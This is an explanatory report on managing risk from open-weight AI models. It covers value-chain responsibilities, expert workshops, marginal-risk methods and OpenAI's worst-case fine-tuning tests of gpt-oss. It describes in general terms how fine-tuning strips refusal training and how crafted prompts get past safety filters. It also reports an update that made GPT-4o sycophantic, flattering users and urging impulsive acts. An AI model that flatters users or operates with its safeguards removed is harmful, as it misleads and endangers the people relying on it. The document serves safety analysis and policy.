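# Safeguarding open-weight AI models: who can reduce harm, and what it costs in access

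## What does releasing a model's weights change?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as what allows a model to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the company that trained it, and can change how it behaves with some further training.

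American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and sell access. Many Chinese developers, and some American ones, publish theirs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, first among open-weight models at the start of December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo ranked first among the American open-weight models, about six months behind. In late October, before Moonshot released its weights, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among the models people could already download.

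After its first round of training, a model can reliably do little except continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it on more data to change its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. The model is first trained on examples of ideal responses. It then produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal training uses the same methods to make a model decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too, but more fine-tuning can undo them.

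A guard model is a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI publishes one, gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks content against a policy that the operator supplies. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, OpenAI made it by fine-tuning its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, so it is also a derivative, a modified version of a released model. A guard model protects only if the person running the main model chooses to run the guard too.

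### Degrees of openness

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained of the mix-up in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open-source software comes with everything needed to study and rebuild it. For a model, that would include the training code and the data, or at least a good description of the data, and developers rarely publish either. Meta's Llama models come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts their use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition asks for.

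Some developers release more than a model's weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia as open source. It places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-source and weights-only releases, because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data. A Swiss public consortium has published a national model with its weights, data and training code.

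Bengio and colleagues divide the range into seven levels. The table follows their scheme, with OLMo as the example of a fully open model.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
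| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt it to their own needs, through the company's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify it | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made it, within licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

A model can move down this table over time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as open-weight in late October, but it was available only through the company's apps and API until Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

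The step from the fourth row to the fifth matters most for controlling harm, because requests no longer have to pass through the developer's machines. Publishing the data and code as well matters a great deal to anyone who wants to check what went into a model ("We might not know what's in there," Landay said of open-weight releases), but someone who wants to remove a safeguard can usually do it with the weights alone.

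### The value chain

Many other people and organizations stand between those who train a model and those who use it. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, maps them and uses the EU AI Act's term "value chain" for the whole set. The paper followed a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2024. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

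Computing suppliers come first. Nvidia makes chips, and cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft rent out machines that contain them. Data suppliers, such as the web archive Common Crawl, provide training data, sometimes without having AI in mind. The developer trains the model and releases the weights, as Moonshot did. A model hub stores the files and distributes them. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which Moonshot used, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

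Adapters modify released models. Meditron, for instance, is a version of Llama for medicine, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a more recent adaptation. Application developers build models into products, such as the chat service at Kimi.ai. Distribution platforms, such as Apple's App Store and YouTube, carry the applications and the content that people make with them. Users are at the end of this chain, and may be a finance company, a patient or anyone using a chatbot. Evaluators such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, work at several of these stages.

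Srikumar and colleagues stress that this sequence is linear on paper but not in practice. A model may be fine-tuned many times or never, and each round brings in new data. One company can also fill several roles. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training its earlier Kimi K3, then put it into its own apps, so it was developer, adapter and application developer at once. Hugging Face stores gpt-oss for download but also runs the model for visitors, and when it does, it can watch for abuse much as an application developer can. A rule that assigned duties by a company's label alone would miss these overlaps. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that governance may have to consider the stage at which someone acts as well as who they are.

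Their example is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. A developer can screen such material out of the training data, and both developers and adapters can add content filters. A hub can act against models tailored to produce these images. An application developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse, and a social media platform can limit the spread of the images. Which of these helps depends on the incident. If the culprit runs a modified model at home, the application developer's tools are irrelevant, and the hub and the platform matter most. With so many parties involved, each can also assume that another has dealt with the problem, and Srikumar and colleagues cite research in which this happened.

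### What the developer gives up

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how releasing a model's weights changes the developer's control over it. On 24 and 25 April, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Tests before launch had mostly looked good, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

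By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made GPT‑4o's sycophancy plain to OpenAI staff. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to receive these changes.

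On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI warned in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI has not released, and note that people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI's own tests gave it no reason to withdraw the models, but if it had found one after the release, it could have done very little about the copies people had already downloaded.

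What OpenAI gave up in August comes to four kinds of control.

A company that runs a model on its own machines can use guard models to filter the inputs and outputs, and customers cannot remove them. Developers can release the same guard models with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but anyone who runs the model can easily turn them off. OpenAI published a "model card" for gpt-oss instead of its usual "system card" because other people would be building the systems around the model, and some of them would need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

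A released model keeps its refusal training, but people who have the weights can fine-tune the model to remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Users can also get closed models to misbehave through carefully written prompts or some companies' fine-tuning services, but the providers have a chance to notice and respond. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

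**Recall.** A hub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere remain. The developer can publish a corrected version, but no one has to install it, and companies that have built products on the old version inherit its flaws. This lack of outside control can also protect users. A clinic running its own copy of a model would not have received the flattering update, because nobody outside the clinic could have replaced its weights.

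When a developer releases a model's weights, it can't see how people use the copies they run on other systems. OpenAI, for example, does not offer gpt-oss through its own API. It tells customers they can download the model from Hugging Face, run it through that site's services, or use rented or self-managed machines. OpenAI therefore has no log of these requests to search for signs of abuse and no accounts to suspend. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one download may serve a million people or nobody. Casper and colleagues point out that this lack of usage data makes both the benefits and the harms of open models hard to measure, leaving little evidence for weighing one against the other.

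How much visibility the rest of the chain loses depends partly on the size of the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, put the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which all but rules out running the model on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Demand for the original Kimi K3 exceeded even Moonshot's computing capacity, so the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a developer draw on computers that other companies have paid for.

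Companies that host open models can be large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host that large can monitor use and cut off customers, even though the model's developer cannot. At the other extreme, Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Nobody can monitor that use, though it doesn't need monitoring. How much misuse hosts can catch depends on how many users choose hosted models over local ones, which Srikumar and colleagues thought was unclear.

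### Misuse and reckless use

People can do harm with an open model on purpose or by accident. Srikumar and colleagues call deliberate harm misuse, and give the example of someone who removes a model's safety guardrails. Reckless use causes harm through ignorance or poor judgement. For example, a small company might put gpt-oss into a counselling app without realising that the download lacks ChatGPT's filters, exposing its customers to responses those filters might have blocked.

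Clear documentation, an easily installed guard model and a sensible default setting would probably have prevented that company's mistake. They would hardly slow down someone determined to make abusive images, who will ignore the documentation and leave the guard model off. The options against misuse are to make the safeguards harder to remove, keep the dangerous ability out of the weights, or strengthen defenses outside the model, such as biosecurity. Srikumar and colleagues argue that product-safety rules should address reckless use as well as misuse, and that misuse may call for separate spending on public safety.

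Some technical failures belong to both categories. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. A person who fine-tunes a model only to make a better legal assistant can therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally, and may not find out unless someone tests the new version before passing it on.

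## What have expert workshops concluded about who should do what?

The Partnership on AI's October 2023 guidance on releasing models safely addressed only the developers who train them. On 11 April 2024, the Partnership turned to the rest of the value chain in a workshop with GitHub that brought together 50 experts from industry, academia and civil society. According to the Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, the experts discussed how to reduce harm from open models "without hindering their accessibility", and which party is best placed to take each step.

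Srikumar and colleagues list fifteen measures in the report that followed in July 2024, grouped by whether they prevent harm, detect it or respond to it. Each measure has at least one primary actor. Some also have secondary actors, who should adapt the measure to their own work or help others carry it out.

| Group | Measure | Primary actors | Secondary actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Source training data responsibly and filter it | Developers | Adapters |
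| Prevent | Test for safety and misuse, internally and with outsiders | Developers | Adapters, application developers |
| Prevent | Label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Developers, application developers | – |
| Prevent | Give later users guidance and safety tools | Developers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Publish a licence that forbids harmful uses | Developers | – |
| Prevent | Moderate hosted models by clear, consistent rules | Hubs | – |
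| Prevent | Add safeguards for the particular use | Adapters, application developers | – |
| Prevent | Release in stages | Developers | – |
| Prevent | Build durable safeguards into the model | Developers | Adapters |
| Prevent | Release models with digital signatures or "fingerprints" | Developers | – |
| Detect | Monitor misuse, unintended use and user feedback | Developers, application developers | Adapters, hubs |
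| Detect | Set up channels for reporting incidents | Developers, hubs, application developers | Adapters |
| Respond | Enforce consequences when users break the rules | Hubs, application developers | – |
| Respond | Set policies for withdrawing models and handling incidents | Developers, hubs | Adapters |
| Respond | Agree on transparency reporting and follow it | Developers, hubs, application developers | – |

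Developers are a primary actor for twelve of the fifteen measures, and the only one for seven. Adapters are a primary actor for one. This fits awkwardly with Srikumar and colleagues' complaint that developers get most of the attention while adapters, hubs and application developers get too little. Developers appear so often partly because ten of the measures are preventive, and they have to take many of those before releasing the weights. Srikumar and colleagues also thought the adapters' business was still taking shape, and suggested that it might deserve closer attention from policymakers as it matured, since modifying a model can introduce new risks.

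Under this allocation, each party's duties should match what it can see and control. Application developers, and hubs that run models for visitors, can look for abuse and cut off those responsible. A hub that only distributes files can do little more than act on complaints and make harmful models harder to find. Because its penalties depend on user accounts, it can suspend someone who uploads a model but may be unable to penalize someone who downloads one. Once the weights are released, the model's developer is largely limited to watching public forums and social media for signs of problems.

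In a closed system, a single company may fill most of these roles. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that this can simplify accountability, but it also lets outsiders see less and concentrates control.

Srikumar and colleagues warn that each party may leave a problem to another, drawing on two studies from 2023. In one, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus examined how developers think about responsibility when AI systems are modular. In the other, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh studied accountability in algorithmic supply chains. Poor documentation adds to the problem, since a company that gets its model third-hand may never learn what the original developer knew about its limits. The proposed remedies mostly aim to improve communication through model documentation, guidance that hubs can display, and shared incident records. But the allocation still leaves some of this risk,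 because three parties have primary responsibility for incident channels. A complaint about a fine-tuned model inside someone else's app could go to all three without being answered.

### Three obstacles

The first obstacle Srikumar and colleagues name is technical. For example, a watermark on a generated image has to survive editing, and people who run an open text model themselves can leave out the step that adds a watermark.

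Decisions about content are also difficult, even when they look like engineering decisions. When a developer chooses which topics a model will refuse, that choice carries over into products the developer never imagined. A refusal that makes sense in a children's app may hinder work at a poison control centre.

The measures vary widely in how well they work. A licence may have little effect if nobody can enforce it, and outside audits need enough skilled auditors. Srikumar and colleagues add that any assessment should count how open models help defenders, a benefit that may outweigh the risks in some areas.

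The organisers had also asked what other fields could teach, and Srikumar and colleagues offer the example of encrypted messaging. Studies found that messaging services could often act effectively against abuse without reading people's messages, although critics had argued that end-to-end encryption would make abuse harder to detect. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because the developer of a downloaded model can't cut off a user by closing an account, as a messaging company can.

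### The Princeton and Columbia meetings

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models held an earlier workshop in September 2023. At the time, EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should exempt open models, and members of the US Congress had asked Meta to explain why it had released LLaMA's weights. Klyman's *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* summarises the views of thirteen speakers, including people from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mozilla, Hugging Face, GitHub and the US government. The speakers made individual proposals but no joint recommendations.

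Peter Cihon of GitHub made the most specific proposal about duties. Under his proposal, all developers of open models would assess risks and provide technical documentation, and only those whose models exceeded some threshold would have to do more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford professor, wanted regulators to ask first what risk a model adds beyond what people can already do, and then whether open models need their own rules. Ho also recommended a system for reporting adverse events, so that regulators could learn which risks were appearing in practice. Melanie Kambadur of Meta asked the open-source community to publish more tools for safety research, such as benchmarks.

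Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University questioned whether closed models are a safe standard of comparison, seeing no guarantee that they were more secure than open ones. Kolter's research showed that carefully constructed inputs could get past models' safety filters, and Kolter called some of these weaknesses "unpatchable bugs". If they can't be fixed, much of the responsibility lies with whoever deploys a model, open or closed, because the deployer decides whether a human checks what it does.

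Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics invited more than 40 people to the first Columbia Convening, on 29 February 2024, to work out what "open" should mean for AI. The meeting did not try to assign duties. According to *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024), participants described three approaches: placing a system on a scale, scoring it against a list of criteria, or declaring it open or closed. The proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), had co-authors from Mozilla, Meta, the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Initiative, which was then working on a definition that would classify systems as either open or closed.

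The meeting's main contribution to the question of responsibility was to treat a release as a series of choices. Code, datasets, weights, guard models and documentation can each be more or less open, and some benefits, such as reproducing a developer's results, depend on a combination of them. Marda lists the benefits of making each part more open and notes that the list leaves out the risks. Srikumar and colleagues took up the idea a few months later, citing Mozilla's *Policy Readout* from the same event. They suggested that a developer could share training data, a model's design or its safety tools instead of the weights, and give different parts to different people.

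Mozilla and Columbia held a second convening in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, this time on safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that more than 45 people took part and that a working group of twelve had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. The co-authors, who included Srikumar, worked at Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the AI Now Institute, among other places.

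They concentrated on application developers, whom François and colleagues describe as often the last link between safety advice and a working product. A company that downloads an open model does not get the filters that usually come with a closed one, so it has to assemble its own protection from tools that overlap and often do not work together. It may also fail to see what needs protecting. For example, hospitals adopted speech-to-text tools to transcribe consultations, and researchers found violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments in the resulting records.

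The participants mainly wanted to make safety work easier. They asked for research on adaptable content filters, open safety tools and safeguards for agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. They also wanted the communities that AI affects to help design safety systems, and a broader account of harm that includes, for example, military uses. Mozilla and Columbia later launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains open safety tools.

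François and colleagues considered only unintentional harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill, not sophisticated attacks. They did not explore in depth who should be held responsible for harm. They argue that people debating openness focus on malicious actors and overlook the careless deployments behind many of today's most pressing problems.

The survey of tools by François and colleagues shows that some of the duties in the Partnership's table would be hard to carry out. Srikumar and colleagues ask developers to filter their training data, with child sexual abuse material as the critical example. François and colleagues found that the available filters matched files against databases of known images, so they missed new or synthetic ones. Developers needed permission to use some of the tools, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and nobody had published an open benchmark for testing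 a model's child safety. A small developer that accepted these duties could therefore lack the means to carry them out.

### Deciding when to hold back the weights

Srikumar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had yet spelled out how much risk should count against releasing a model's weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, held two workshops on the problem in 2026, one in Paris at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and the other in Shanghai at the World AI Conference, with the research organisation FAR.AI.

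Both workshops informed a framework that Concordia published with the Chinese company Z.ai in November. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, thank the participants as a group but do not say what either workshop agreed. Five of the eight contributors are from Concordia and three from Z.ai.

Z.ai has a direct interest here because it releases open-weight models. In August it was preparing to release one that it said rivalled leading Western systems in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026).

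The framework covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. Tse and colleagues address misuse and accidents but leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They consider four factors to decide how much risk is too much. Suppose, for example, that a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

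**Deployment environment** means where the model will run and under what oversight. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can limit use and watch for attacks. Once it publishes the weights, the model may end up in a bank, a hospital or someone's private project, with no common supervision.

**Threat source** means who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights gives all of them access. They can also help one another. For example, a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model, which ordinary users can then download without knowing how to modify it themselves.

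**Enabling capability** is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced team could make it do through fine-tuning, since its behaviour at release is a poor guide. For example, the US standards agency NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was potentially more resistant to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But NIST warned that people who host such models themselves can circumvent the safeguards.

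**Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. In this example, it would depend largely on how quickly defenders could find and fix the same flaws. Open weights can help by letting defenders run the model on their own systems and adapt it.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. An ability may therefore be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous in an open one, and that judgement can change as defences improve. But Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", and a file on a public hub reaches every society with an internet connection, including those with the weakest defences.

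The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the **green zone**, the developer can publish the weights with documentation and continue to collect feedback. A model qualifies only if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards, so good refusal training alone cannot qualify a dangerous model.

Models in the **yellow zone** are tolerable only with extra measures from both developers and hubs. The options include releasing in stages, giving vetted researchers access, and offering the model through an API while considering whether to publish the weights. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer check customers' identities, filter requests or monitor use, so a yellow rating usually means keeping the weights from the general public, at least for a time.

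In the **red zone**, the model has crossed a defined limit, for example on biological or cyber threats, and the developer suspends the release. If someone discovers the problem only after the release, the developer cannot undo it and the rest of the value chain has to respond.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the burden of safeguarding open-weight models shifts to training, to hubs and to companies that deploy the models. They regard filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because removing a safeguard cannot restore knowledge that the model never acquired, though a user can still supply the missing information later. Once a model is released, hubs and deploying companies become the main parties still able to check identities and monitor use.

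The outward shift in responsibility gives hubs a difficult job. Srikumar and colleagues had already noted that a hub has more power over people who upload models than over those who download them, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A hub could require every downloader to prove their identity, but students and independent researchers would then lose some of the easy access that makes open models useful to them.

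### What the agreement is worth

The Partnership's workshop, the second Columbia meeting and the 2026 framework all assign work to others besides the developer. Documentation and outside testing come up repeatedly, as does the idea that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. Ho made this point about added risk at Princeton and Stanford in 2023, and Tse and colleagues include it in their framework.

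The sharpest disagreements arise because the groups had different people in mind. François and colleagues were thinking mostly of well-meaning companies with inadequate tools and of users with little skill. A free, easy-to-install guard model is a major improvement for these people. Tse and colleagues planned for a professional team that would delete the guard model, so they put more weight on the training data and on the decision to release. Srikumar and colleagues tried to address both cases, which helps explain why their list is so long.

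Nobody has settled who is liable when an open-weight model causes harm. Mitchell Baker, then the chief executive of Mozilla, told the 2023 workshop that liability was unresolved even for closed software. François and colleagues left the question outside their scope. Three years after Baker spoke, Tse and colleagues still treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

The points of agreement are also less independent than the number of meetings suggests. Cihon spoke at the 2023 workshop and helped with the Partnership's report. Klyman wrote the recap of that workshop, contributed to the same report and co-wrote the second Columbia proceedings. Nik Marda of Mozilla contributed to the Partnership's report and to both Columbia proceedings. Tse and colleagues cite Stephen Casper's work on open technical problems, and he commented on their draft. Experts in a small field can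 be expected to meet often, but repeated agreement among the same people adds less evidence each time.

The workshop hosts had positions of their own. Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated an open letter in October 2023, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. GitHub, which hosts about 1.6 million AI-related repositories according to its *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI*, lobbied for changes to the EU AI Act. Srikumar and colleagues cite a GitHub submission to NTIA when they distinguish reckless use from misuse. They also warn that reviewing models before upload could make a hub look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. This concern is reasonable, but a hub would also have an interest in raising it. Of the 28 attendees and reviewers they name, four worked at GitHub and none at Meta or Hugging Face.

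Readers can at least check those names. A statement from another expert workshop, in December 2024, which the Center for Data Innovation hosts on its website, also recommends concentrating on the added risk of open models. The organisers promised anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell whose interests the participants represented.

People who run hubs and build products are well placed to report what they can see and which controls they have, so the workshops are fairly reliable on who *could* take a measure. They offer much less evidence on whether the measure would work. Srikumar and colleagues call their allocation an "initial workshop consensus" and mark parts of it as needing exploration. They discuss the difficulties of each measure but report no trials of their own. The case for filtering training data is stronger because Tse and colleagues cite experiments published in 2025, after the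 Partnership's workshop. Much of the rest still lacked such support in March 2026, when Casper and colleagues found limited research on safety tools for open-weight models and listed 16 unsolved technical problems.

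## How is the added risk of a release measured?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing how much risk open models add. It defines this "marginal risk" as the extent to which open models raise the danger of deliberate misuse above the level that closed models, or older technology such as web search, already create.

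An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but it adds little risk if anyone can find the same information online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack.

The added risk of a release, or marginal risk, depends on the baseline the evaluator compares the model with. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute (total) risk because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence. But absolute risk still matters for interpreting a percentage increase.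 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The threats they examine include the automated search for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into a system.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to small groups and states.
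2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. They can layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, and pay outsiders to report bugs.
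4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer in this respect, since a provider that sees a customer hunting for flaws can't easily tell an attacker from a security researcher.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any new risk. Researchers had already used language models to make a popular fuzzer cover more code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do.
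6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk to be low. The assumptions in the sixth step now look much weaker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare. This gave defenders better access, but that advantage lasts only until attackers can download a similar model.

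Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent, finding considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models could be tailored to a particular person and then used by someone with no skill. Many ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, and there had already been several incidents with clear victims. A general claim about how much risk open models add therefore isn't very informative unless it specifies the threat.

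Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found that six had skipped steps in analyzing the risk. They noted that these gaps did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk. They also acknowledged that their method cannot weigh the risk of a release against its benefits or cover threats nobody has thought of.

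Later work has tried to put numbers on the steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in scenarios such as a criminal group holding a small company's data to ransom, first assuming that attackers get no significant benefit from AI, then that every attacker makes full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends recording what the attacker already has, which bottleneck the model removes, and how much faster the attacker can then work or how much less skill they need. These are harder to establish than a test score. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a similar problem in biology, where it remains unclear what good results on a test of a model's abilities mean for the actual risk to society.

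### Testing the worst case

Before a release there are no incidents to count, so developers have to rely mostly on tests. Many have tested the model they are about to publish and reported how often it refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will modify the model.

OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show that testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. One test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it beat the human experts' baseline of roughly 20%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen models of various sizes with and without their safeguards,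 and found that the difference in dangerous ability grew as the models got larger.

A worst-case test measures what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it to be better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI ran one on the larger gpt-oss model before its August 2025 release. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They acted as the attacker themselves, using the company's most effective internal training methods.

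OpenAI tested gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level. For biology, it gave the model a web browser and trained it on specialist material. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

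The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below that level too. In biology, the researchers also compared this version with three open models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

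| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Biology: finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Biology: long answers on creating a threat | Worse | Too close to call |
| Biology: troubleshooting protocols from experts' own labs | Worse | Clearly better |
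| Biology: four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Cybersecurity: professional puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Cybersecurity: five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The biology training clearly raised gpt-oss's scores, although the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, but this had no obvious effect on the results. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

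In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. The model failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code in private but would probably deter an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

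The cybersecurity half of the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not measure marginal risk against other open models. In that half, the case for releasing gpt-oss rested on its low absolute ability.

The biology comparison has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not give DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen the hostile training it gave gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But its training sets were small and its tools simple, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps an attacker would find difficult and that some differences between models were small enough to be noise.

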